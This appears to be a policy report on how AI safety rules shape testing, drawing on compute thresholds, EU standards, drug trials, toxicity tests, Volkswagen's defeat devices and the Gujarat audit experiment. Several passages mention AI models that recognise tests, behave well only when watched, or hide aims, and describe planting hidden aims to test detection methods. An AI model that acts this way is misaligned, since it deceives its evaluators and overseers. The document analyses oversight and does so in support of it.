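Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2024 would take 0.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. It would fall below the European threshold but be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each answer, and a count of training operations does not include that computation.

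Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If officials care about a fixed danger, such as a model having enough knowledge to make a particular weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. If they want to reach only the few most advanced models, it should rise with the size of the largest training runs, or the duties will spread to companies that are years behind the leaders. A single number cannot serve both purposes for long, and people who disagree about whether 10<sup>25</sup> is too high or too low may be disagreeing about its purpose.

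A company that runs an outdated test still has to examine its model and may notice a problem, but a company whose model falls below an outdated threshold has none of the heavier duties. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and classify a model below it as carrying systemic risk. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not carry that risk. California reviews its definitions annually, but the review leads only to recommendations.

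### What the rules actually fix

No rule discussed so far requires a company to run a particular AI benchmark. EN 18286 could have required one, but the October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, consists mostly of definitions and procedures. A company must set a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities, control its documents, manage changes and monitor its systems after sale. It may use cited standards, other standards or its own technical solutions to show that a system meets the Act's other requirements. The draft's example is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a method it developed from its own study of the risks.

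The draft's vocabulary is more rigid. It defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001, the general international standard on quality, also counts what customers expect. A danger that no regulation mentions therefore falls outside "quality", although the draft does require a company to run its system in a way that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition comes close to equating compliance with safety, which the President's Commission on Three Mile Island warned against.

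The draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition is hard to apply to some AI dangers, because nobody can estimate the probability that a new model is hiding its aims. Where likelihoods are unknown, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should call for scenarios built from known kinds of failure. The term "hazard" covers a deceptive model more easily, because it means any potential source of harm.

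Differences in vocabulary have already delayed one standard. The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for companies' AI management systems, for Article 17. It concluded that the standard and the Act used "risk" in different senses and that their management systems had different objectives, so it asked for a new text, which became EN 18286. This is some evidence against ossification, since the Commission turned down an existing standard even though accepting it would have saved years.

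For general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These requirements conflict when the best method is too new to have been standardised. The *Code of Practice* leans towards the newer method, because signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. Signing also brings no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide according to the Commission's FAQ, so signatories don't have the same legal reason to keep using an old test.

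American guidance is looser, as Choi found with the voluntary frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An international standard that named a benchmark could still affect Californian companies, because state laws require them to describe how they use such standards. European committees can also adopt international standards in full.

The claim that AI rules freeze tests therefore describes the rules in force in December 2026 poorly, but it is more plausible as a prediction. "State of the art" means little until somebody decides what it covers, and a cautious company will probably copy whatever tests its largest rivals ran last year. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should also leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and let an outsider verify compliance objectively. An old benchmark with a pass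 mark meets those criteria more easily than an open-ended search for unknown failures.

Reproducibility is hard to achieve because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives safe answers 80% of the time and a standard sets the pass mark at 78%. If laboratories each test it with 200 questions, roughly one in five will score it below the mark by chance. With 2,000 questions, about one in a hundred will. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to treat a result as reproducible when the measured property stays stable under controlled changes, and to require laboratories to report the variation between runs. This would improve measurement without tying companies to one set of questions.

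The people who write standards influence what the standards contain. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in the committee, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. But it added that it held no official figures and could not see who employed the experts. In November 2026 the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

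Openness affects whether flawed tests stay in standards, because outside researchers are the people most likely to know that a test has failed. They can comment on drafts during public consultation, but they can't normally see the committee's working documents, and copyright has restricted access to finished standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once a standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, when changing it is slowest.

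### The complaint that standards are too vague

Many researchers who study the AI Act have the opposite worry, that standards will leave too much open. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but specifies no metric or minimum. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the planned standard on accuracy to explain how to choose, measure and document a metric, but to leave the difficult choices to companies.

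Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma. A program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cancer. Another program finds 18 of the 20 cases and wrongly alarms 500 healthy people. Its accuracy is only 94.98%, but most doctors would prefer it. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Under a standard that covers only procedure, the company that sells the app makes that decision, and an official who dislikes the result has no numerical threshold to enforce.

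Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found the same problem with robustness, which is roughly how well a system keeps working when conditions change. They argue that robustness can't be tested until someone specifies what must stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. A medical scanner may need to cope with different machines and patients of different sizes, while a self-driving car has to withstand people who deliberately try to fool it. The one international document on robustness that European bodies had adopted gives a general overview of methods and covers only neural networks.

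Vagueness also makes safetywashing easier, and regulators will find it hard to bring a case if they cannot say what would count as failure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that companies will fall back on the superficial comparisons between models that are common in machine learning.

For the high-risk systems that the European standards cover, the complaint that standards are too vague is better supported than the worry that they will lock in early tests. These systems do specific tasks that change slowly, so a precise test for a melanoma app could stay useful for years, and patients are harmed when there isn't one. Regulators could still keep such a test for too long (see "Regulation that created measurement science in drugs, toxicology and air pollution" on long-lived toxicity tests), but an outdated test of whether an app finds tumours is better than none.

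The case for precise standards is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models. Tests for these models stay useful for little more than a year, and for some dangers, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, no existing method is good enough to write into a standard. Companies following a precise standard would trust measurements of the wrong thing. A vague standard leaves them free to look for better methods, though it gives them no particular reason to.

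Several researchers propose keeping the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly where they are easy to change. Bisconti and Galisai would have general standards set procedures and the form of the evidence, while separate documents for fields such as medicine, rail and banking set the numerical requirements. Tamponi and colleagues want to add a repository of benchmarks and methods that companies can contribute to as they learn. A standard could then require a company to use a current test from the repository without naming one, so the committee would not have to vote again each time a test stopped working.

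The arrangement would shift the dispute to who controls the repository. Companies would know the newest methods best and would have reason to propose tests that their own models pass. They would have little reason to report that a convenient test had stopped working, though OpenAI did so with a benchmark it had released. Whoever ran the repository would need the authority to remove a test over a company's objections and the expertise to know when to remove it, but there is a shortage of people who can judge whether a test is sound.

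## Regulation that created measurement science in drugs, toxicology and air pollution

Drug regulators once had the same shortage of people who could judge a test. In the early 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, had about ten statisticians with doctorates. By 2013 it had about 160, according to *Promoting the Science of Regulatory Statistics in Support of Regulatory Decisionmaking* (O'Neill, 2013). O'Neill joined the agency in 1971, when many people thought it had no interesting statistical problems. He credits its staff with helping to create "a new field of regulatory statistics".

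In drug regulation, a legal duty to measure something seems to have produced a science of measuring it, and rules on poisonous chemicals and air pollution had similar effects. This is the best kind of evidence against the worry that AI rules will displace research. In each field, however, an official measure also misled people for years.

### The law that made drug companies run controlled trials

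From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA by "all methods reasonably applicable" that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* quotes the agency's former chief lawyer on the evidence companies submitted. A company's doctor would hand out samples, and a physician would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine". One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, meaning no comparable patients who went without the treatment.

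Better methods already existed. In postwar Britain, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill had too little of the antibiotic streptomycin to treat every patient in a tuberculosis study, so he assigned patients to the drug at random. This stopped doctors from choosing their healthier patients for the drug, which would have made it look more effective than it was. Hill published the results in 1948, 14 years before any American law required a trial of this quality.

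After thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects, Congress in 1962 required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a new drug worked. Congress defined neither term and left that to experts. Junod reports that the industry did not see how much this conceded, while a government lawyer saw at once that it gave officials "all kinds of power".

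The FDA worked out the details over the next two decades. Its 1963 rules set out phases of testing. Phase I usually gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn about side effects and doses. Phase II is the first controlled study of whether the drug works, with up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III involves several hundred to several thousand. Rules completed in 1970 described an acceptable study and excluded uncontrolled studies as evidence that a drug worked. In the late 1970s the agency helped write nearly 30 guidelines for particular kinds of drug, such as antidepressants and ulcer drugs.

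Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone. There were more than 3,400, and the National Academy of Sciences assembled 30 expert panels to make a first assessment. The review removed over 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. It also trained FDA staff, who published hundreds of critiques of the old studies. One reviewer called those studies "inadequate beyond belief". But the work has lasted more than 60 years. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a hormone combination from May 2026 and a few cases that remain open. The drugs in those cases may stay on sale until they are decided.

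### What the statisticians worked out

Much of the new science concerned how an honest trial can give a wrong answer. Suppose 200 patients enter a trial of a useless drug, half of them on a placebo, and 20 die in each group. In the drug group, 20 of the sickest patients stop taking the drug because of side effects, and 12 of those die. If the researchers leave these 20 out because they didn't finish the treatment, the drug group has eight deaths among 80 patients, or 10%, against 20% on the placebo, and the drug seems to halve the death rate.

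The remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. Lewis and Machin (1993), in *Intention to treat*, note that FDA guidelines endorsed it in 1988 and Nordic guidelines did so in 1989.

Statisticians can also calculate how often a drug approval rule will let a useless drug through. According to *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*, the FDA typically wants at least two convincing trials. The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If the company runs exactly two trials, the chance that both succeed is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. If it runs five and submits the best two, the chance is about 0.6%, or one in 170. A regulator needs to know how many trials a company ran as well as how many succeeded.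 An AI company that runs a dangerous-capability test five times with different prompts and publishes only the most reassuring result gains the same advantage, and nobody can calculate the size of that advantage without the other four results.

*The Evolving Role of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Fu and Xia, 2026) describes a surge in hiring after 1962, when companies realised that approval would depend on well-designed trials. For a long time, much of the statisticians' work was compliance. Even after the early 1980s, when the FDA began to require a statistical review of every application, they mostly calculated sample sizes and ran analyses that others had planned. Many began to shape the trials themselves only in the 1990s, so the profession that the legal requirement created did little research of its own for roughly 30 years.

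The FDA could also hold new methods back. By the 1990s statisticians had described adaptive trials, which change in preplanned ways as results come in, for instance by dropping a dose that isn't working. Companies hesitated to use them because regulators were cautious about departures from a fixed design. The FDA published draft guidance in 2010 and a final version in 2019, and adaptive trials are now common.

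Fu and Xia work at the drug company Amgen and were writing for fellow statisticians, so they had reason to emphasize the profession's rise. Cheaper computing and public spending on medical research also contributed to that rise, and no similar country went without a drug law long enough to serve as a comparison. It is fair to conclude that the 1962 law spread a method scientists had already shown to work, and that companies paid to refine it because they needed approval.

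### The CAST trial and the trouble with surrogates

A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in a drug trial that matters little to patients in itself but seems to predict something that does, as blood pressure predicts strokes. Trials that use one are faster and cheaper because researchers do not have to wait for the outcome itself.

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they often had extra, badly timed heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for them. Many thought it would be unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo because the drugs seemed so obviously to work, according to *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), an article from the US National Institutes of Health.

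The doubters got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, and 1,727 of 2,309 (75%) had fewer extra beats as a result. Only those patients went on to the main trial, in which chance decided who received a drug and who received a placebo. After an average of ten months, the researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results:

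| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs killed about one extra patient for every 22 who took them. A third drug, moricizine, did no better, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early too.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient in the table before the main trial began, so the deaths cannot be explained by a failure to move the surrogate. This is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure. Extra beats and sudden death were correlated, perhaps because a damaged heart produces both, but suppressing the beats did not remove the danger. The drugs also added a new danger, though researchers could not say exactly how.

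Companies had helped to make extra heartbeats the official measure, according to a reconstruction by the philosopher Bennett Holman that Leefmann (2021) retells in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*. The FDA and drug companies jointly organised a conference on whether trials should count deaths or extra beats. The cardiologist who led it had company support, invited mostly speakers who favoured counting beats, and cut off critics who asked for a debate. The FDA accepted the conference's conclusion in favour of counting beats, although several of its own people acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann adopts this account for the sake of his argument and does not test it.

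Publicly funded research exposed the mistake. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary on the website of the US government's heart institute, describes a pilot study that began in 1982 and a full trial that began in 1987. A company already selling a drug had little reason to pay for a study that could only confirm what doctors already believed or end the drug's sales.

Regulators kept using surrogates after CAST. Some have held up well, and many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do prevent strokes and heart attacks. In 1992 the FDA gained explicit authority to approve drugs early based on a surrogate, usually on condition that the company did further studies. It now publishes a table of more than 100 surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites reviews in which over half of American and European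 drug approvals relied on surrogates. According to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, 61 of the 105 "breakthrough" drug uses approved through the ordinary route between 2013 and 2023 were approved on surrogates alone. Nine of those 61 approvals relied on a surrogate that was not in the FDA's table.

Cancer drugs show what can happen when the follow-up is weak. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of approvals from 2008 to 2012, two-thirds of which relied on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage. After about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved this way either had not been shown to help patients live longer or had an unknown effect on survival. Many of these drugs may help, but patients had taken them for years without evidence that they prolong life.

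The better method can also become a rule that people apply too widely. CAST studied patients who had recently had a heart attack, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) objects that doctors came to avoid flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. Randomised trials began as a remedy for weak evidence, but Paneth, Joyner and Casadevall (2022) argue in *The fossilization of randomized clinical trials* that the method has become so dominant that some people treat any other evidence as useless.

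### How the LD50 test outlasted its critics

Toxicology has the best example of a bad test that survived because so many governments agreed on it. The LD50 of a substance is the single dose expected to kill half the animals in a test group. The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced the LD50 test in 1927, and it could use up to 150 animals, according to *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*. Regulators came to require it for many kinds of chemicals.

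In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, standardised the test at 45 animals. The same year its members agreed on the mutual acceptance of data, which requires governments to accept safety results from another member country if the laboratory used an OECD test guideline and followed the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, which cover matters such as calibration and record-keeping. The OECD estimates that its shared guidelines and related tools save more than €309 million a year. Seven non-member countries had joined the agreement by 2020, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*.

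The agreement also made the old test hard to replace. Suppose a company wants to sell a weedkiller in 20 countries. One LD50 test on 45 rats satisfies all of them. If one country accepts a new method that uses 12 rats, the company gains nothing by using it, because the other 19 still require the LD50 and running both tests would take 57 rats. The new method becomes worthwhile only when the OECD adopts it for everyone.

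Critics had a strong case long before that happened. In the 1980s, the toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden described the test as little more than "a ritual mass execution of animals". Much of its precision was also wasted, because officials used the result mainly to put a substance into a broad class for labelling and transport. One such class runs from 300 to 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a substance gets the same label whether the true figure is 800 or 1,000. Even so, this and similar tests accounted for about a third of all animals used in toxicology in the 1990s.

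The OECD dropped the classical test in 2002, 75 years after Trevan proposed it. The replacements use eight to 12 animals. Researchers give a dose to a few animals and use the result to choose the next dose. In one replacement, the fixed dose procedure, they look for clear signs of poisoning instead of waiting for deaths. The mutual acceptance agreement then helped the new methods, since every member had to accept them.

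The LD50 test was wasteful and cruel, but its results kept their meaning for decades because the dose that killed a rat stayed roughly the same from 1930 to 2000. AI benchmarks lose their meaning much sooner, so the OECD's slow process for changing its methods, which involves experts and officials from many countries, would suit them badly.

### A ban that arrived before the tests

The European Union pushed toxicology by forbidding a method instead of requiring one. In 1993 it passed a law banning the sale, from 1998, of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals. It postponed the ban twice because replacement tests were not ready, and a 2003 law set firmer dates. Testing cosmetic ingredients on animals became illegal in the EU in 2009, and the ban on selling products that relied on new animal tests took full effect in 2013.

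Europe had also set up a public centre in the early 1990s to check whether replacements for animal tests worked. Its staff had several laboratories run each candidate test on the same coded chemicals and compared the results. CORDIS's *OECD acceptance for alternative test methods pioneered at the Joint Research Centre* describes the first four tests to pass the full process. Three detect whether a chemical corrodes the skin, two of them by using skin grown from human cells, and the fourth detects whether a chemical becomes harmful to skin in sunlight. Testing for these two kinds of harm had used an estimated 15,000 animals a year in Europe, and one of the tests on grown skin cost half as much as the animal test.

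These tests arrived before the bans took full effect, so the bans cannot be the whole cause. But the threat of a ban had been in law since 1993, which gave cosmetics companies a reason to support the work, and the public centre gave them a way to have the results recognised. Without the centre, a ban would probably have produced private tests that no regulator accepted.

When the 2013 deadline arrived, researchers still had no full replacement for animal tests of long-term poisoning or harm to reproduction. The EU let the ban take effect anyway, which leaves a company with a new ingredient in a difficult position. This is the reverse of O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger, under which a law takes effect only once a method exists. The European approach produced methods for the easier problems but not the harder ones, much as a sceptic would expect.

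Validation of skin corrosion tests had its own weakness, because the existing results came mostly from rabbits and checking them on human volunteers would be unethical. If the rabbit test is right about human skin for 80 of 100 chemicals, a cell test that is right about all 100 will disagree with it on 20 and appear only 80% accurate. A cell test that reproduces the rabbit test's mistakes will appear 100% accurate. Validating a new AI safety test by its agreement with an older one carries the same risk.

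### Air pollution and the definition of a measurement

American air pollution law made measurement a legal question from the start. When the EPA limits a pollutant, it also publishes a reference method, a detailed procedure whose result counts as the official concentration. For fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across), a pump draws about 24 cubic metres of air through a filter over 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. The limit in 1997 was a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A filter at a site exactly at the limit would therefore collect about 360 micrograms on average, so little that small handling errors could change whether a county met the limit.

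The EPA will accept another instrument if its readings match the reference method's when the two run side by side. Manufacturers can therefore sell faster or cheaper monitors without waiting for the agency to rewrite the rule. But matching the reference method means matching its faults too. Some particles evaporate from the filter before anyone weighs it, and an instrument that catches them all can look less accurate than one that misses the same share. (Zou's study of monitors that ran one day in six found a different weakness, in the calendar and not the instrument.)

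Large power stations have had to measure their chimney emissions continuously since the 1990s, when Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Because each tonne had a price, buyers and sellers needed figures they could trust. If a monitor fails, the operator must substitute a value that becomes less favourable as more data go missing. An AI rule could copy this by treating a dangerous ability as present until a company has tested for it, so that companies would gain nothing from looking less closely.

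The 1997 fine-particle standard is the clearest case of a rule that brought money for research. The EPA relied heavily on two studies that followed Americans for years and found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles. Industry groups attacked the studies, and some scientists thought the evidence was weak. Congress responded by increasing the research budget and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government, to set the priorities. The EPA and the states also had to build a national network of monitors, since few places measured fine particles. In 2000 an independent team hired by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the vehicle industry jointly fund, reanalysed the two studies and largely confirmed them.

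Here the rule preceded much of the science, and the dispute over the rule led to funding for better science. This worked partly because the standard's critics and defenders agreed that researchers could settle the question by counting recorded deaths.

### Cars that recognised the test

For decades, governments tested car exhausts in laboratories, where a car on rollers followed a published pattern of speeds. The pattern made results comparable, but manufacturers also knew exactly what the test would involve. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. These cars turned their pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

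In 2013 and 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Regulators in California and at the EPA pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 the EPA announced that it had found illegal software. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

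The portable instruments owed much to an earlier case. In 1998 American officials caught truck engine makers using software that relaxed pollution controls at motorway speeds. The settlement required those companies to measure emissions from trucks on the road, and it paid for West Virginia University to develop the equipment that was later used to expose another group of companies.

European officials had been preparing a road test since 2011, after the EU's own scientists found that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The scandal made it harder for governments and manufacturers to resist it. From September 2017 new types of car had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one, though at first their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

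The Volkswagen case resembles the problem of AI models that behave well only when they recognise a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software and knew what it did, while an AI model may have learned to recognise tests without its developer intending it or noticing. The remedy also depended on measuring nitrogen oxides, which instruments could detect wherever the car went. A company can monitor how people use its model in ordinary service, but it has nothing comparable to measure when a hidden aim has not yet affected anything the model does.

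### Which of these conditions AI safety has

The cases that went well had four things in common. Researchers could check the official test against a measurable outcome. Public money paid for work that companies had no reason to fund. The regulator employed scientists who could argue with the industry's scientists. There was some way to replace a method once a better one appeared. The 1962 drug law had a further advantage because the controlled trial existed before Congress required it.

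AI safety research is weakest at measuring outcomes. One drug trial showed that a trusted surrogate was wrong only after 78 of its 1,455 patients had died. The worst outcomes that AI safety researchers want to prevent have never happened, and nobody would run a trial that counted them, so researchers have to use substitutes of uneven quality.

Some lesser harms, such as wrong medical advice or successful fraud, do occur and can be counted, so tests for them can be checked much as drug tests are. For weapons, a trial with volunteers can show whether a high score on a question set predicts success at harmless laboratory tasks. The last step, from those tasks to a working weapon, would remain unchecked, and CAST showed that an unchecked last step can be wrong. Such an error could as easily overstate a model's danger as understate it.

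To test methods for detecting deceptive models, researchers can train models to hide an aim and ask a separate team to find it. If the team finds 18 of 20 planted aims, its method has a measured success rate of 90%, which a company's assurance doesn't provide. But that rate applies only to planted aims. An aim that a model picked up by accident may be hidden differently, just as a chemical can affect a rabbit's skin and a person's differently. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting aims in many different ways, but they have no equivalent of the human patients against whom toxicologists can check results from rabbits.

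Public funding is in better shape, since governments already pay for some AI testing and alignment research, for example through the UK institute. Regulators' own expertise is at an early stage, but that alone is not discouraging, because the FDA also started with little. Nearly a decade after the 1962 law, it had about ten statisticians with doctorates, and O'Neill remembers "no guidance, no process, and little history to build on". From the 1990s, fees from drug companies let it hire in waves about every five years. New York plans to charge large AI developers for its new office, which could grow in the same way.

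The FDA could also keep a drug off the market until the company produced better evidence, a power the state AI offices lack. The American state AI laws resemble the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 one, because they set no standard for an adequate risk assessment. Under the 1938 law, companies sent in letters from satisfied doctors as evidence. The European rules are stronger, and their phrase "state of the art" could do for AI what "adequate and well-controlled" did for drugs, if officials have the experts and a method to define it.

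Test methods are easier to replace under AI rules than in any other field discussed here, because companies mostly choose their own tests and can change them. The LD50 could hardly have lasted 75 years under such rules. But when companies use different tests, nobody can compare their results, and statisticians cannot learn how often a test is wrong if few people run it. The EPA avoided both problems by keeping one reference method and approving any instrument that matched it, which works only if the reference method is good.

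Time is also a difficulty. Drug regulators took eight years to define a good study and about two decades to make statistical review routine, while patients kept taking much the same kinds of medicine. Frontier models, by contrast, change several times a year. A measurement science could probably still form around frequent harms and the early steps towards building a weapon, because their outcomes can be counted. For hidden aims in models, the law would require measurement before anyone had run an equivalent of Hill's streptomycin trial.

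## Whether outside audits keep compliance honest

The FDA checks drug companies' trials with its own statisticians. US states that regulate AI have few comparable experts, and lawmakers increasingly expect outside auditors to do the checking. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, California is setting up a register of AI auditors, and six large technology companies voluntarily agreed at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors. An honest auditor could expose a company that files reports on tests it never ran. But the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor may read the company's paperwork without examining the model.

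### Auditing the controls or auditing the model

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* why auditors so often examine paperwork. An auditor with a few days at a hospital cannot re-examine every patient's treatment, so he checks the hospital's system for controlling treatment, such as its written procedures, signatures and minutes of meetings where managers reviewed results. Power called this the "control of control". A hospital can pass such an audit without anybody learning whether its patients got better.

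Power also described how organisations respond to audits. Some keep the audit separate from the real work by having a specialist office produce the records auditors want. In others, the audit changes the work because staff shift towards tasks that leave a record. At an AI company, a separate office would protect researchers' time without making anyone safer. If staff favoured recorded tasks instead, they would neglect research, as critics of regulation fear.

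Suppose a company's safety framework promises to test each model on 500 questions about biological weapons and to add stronger filters if the score exceeds 60%. An auditor of the framework finds that staff ran the test on time, recorded a score of 52% and sent it to an executive with the authority to stop the release. The company passes. An auditor of the model gives it to untrained volunteers and finds that it guides many of them through harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps towards a weapon. The company has kept its promise, and the model is still dangerous. (Haddon-Cave listed the same fault among those of British safety cases after the Nimrod crash.)

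The new state laws mostly concern the framework. According to Mondaq, California defines a "covered" AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The Illinois audit is similar.

Auditors have good reason to look beyond the model, though. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk also comes from a company's hardware and decision-making, and that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. An auditor who tested only the released product in the example would miss a more capable model running unsupervised on the company's own computers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, with access to confidential information, and to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Power's criticism applies to audits that stop at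 the controls, so it would not apply to the audits they propose.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Economists have tested how much auditors' dependence on the companies they audit distorts their reports. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who reported falsely.

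By 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the laboratory work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, most of them in textiles. They left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with three changes:

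- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.

The rechecks also gave the researchers something rare, a measurement of the truth to set beside each report. For particles from boiler chimneys, they counted the readings that fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

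| | Auditors reported | Rechecks found |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particle limit, when 59% actually did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, so the gain did not come from hiring better auditors.

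The factories also cut their emissions by 28% on average, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Average particle levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the limit of 150. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Rohini Pande, one of the researchers, said in *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) that for some of the worst offenders, cutting pollution had become cheaper than persuading an auditor to lie.

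The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the rechecks mattered most, or whether any of them would work alone.

A second part of the study more than doubled the number of government inspections, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year per plant. Inspectors caught more violations, and the board sent more warnings, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. Pollution fell about half as much as under the new audits, and the researchers could not distinguish the fall from chance. In a preliminary analysis, they concluded that inspections had a weak effect because sanctions were several steps away. But the margin of error ranged from a slight rise in pollution to a larger fall than under the new audits, so the result is thin evidence that inspection fails.

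The audits were backed by the threat of penalties. Almost 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off for a time in the year before the experiment. In 2010 the court told the board to act on audit reports, after manufacturers had complained that it ignored them (Harvard Kennedy School 2016, a teaching case on the episode). That order covered both groups of plants, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it may have made honest reports more frightening.

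Gujarat adopted random assignment and a fixed fee across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the official any choice. It is less certain whether the results held up at that scale. A post on the policy blog gulzar05 (2015) expressed doubt that the state could supervise the long series of steps that officials have to manage, from selecting auditors openly to running the second checks.

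### What an auditor gains by being lenient

The old system's safeguards failed because auditors were too unlikely to be caught for the penalties to outweigh the profit from leniency. In a hypothetical case, a lenient report keeps a client worth $1 million in future profit, and getting caught costs the auditor $4 million in fines and other lost business. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above one in four, and few regulators recheck that often. If someone else assigns the clients, a lenient report wins no future business, so even a small chance of a recheck is enough to deter it. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that random assignment makes it cheaper to reward honesty.

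Credit-rating agencies had the worst version of these incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Keller Scholl (a policy analyst, not the Scholl who wrote about safetywashing) uses them as a warning for AI in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalty for a bad rating came roughly a decade later and never threatened the firm's survival. Government certification of the agencies did not change these incentives.

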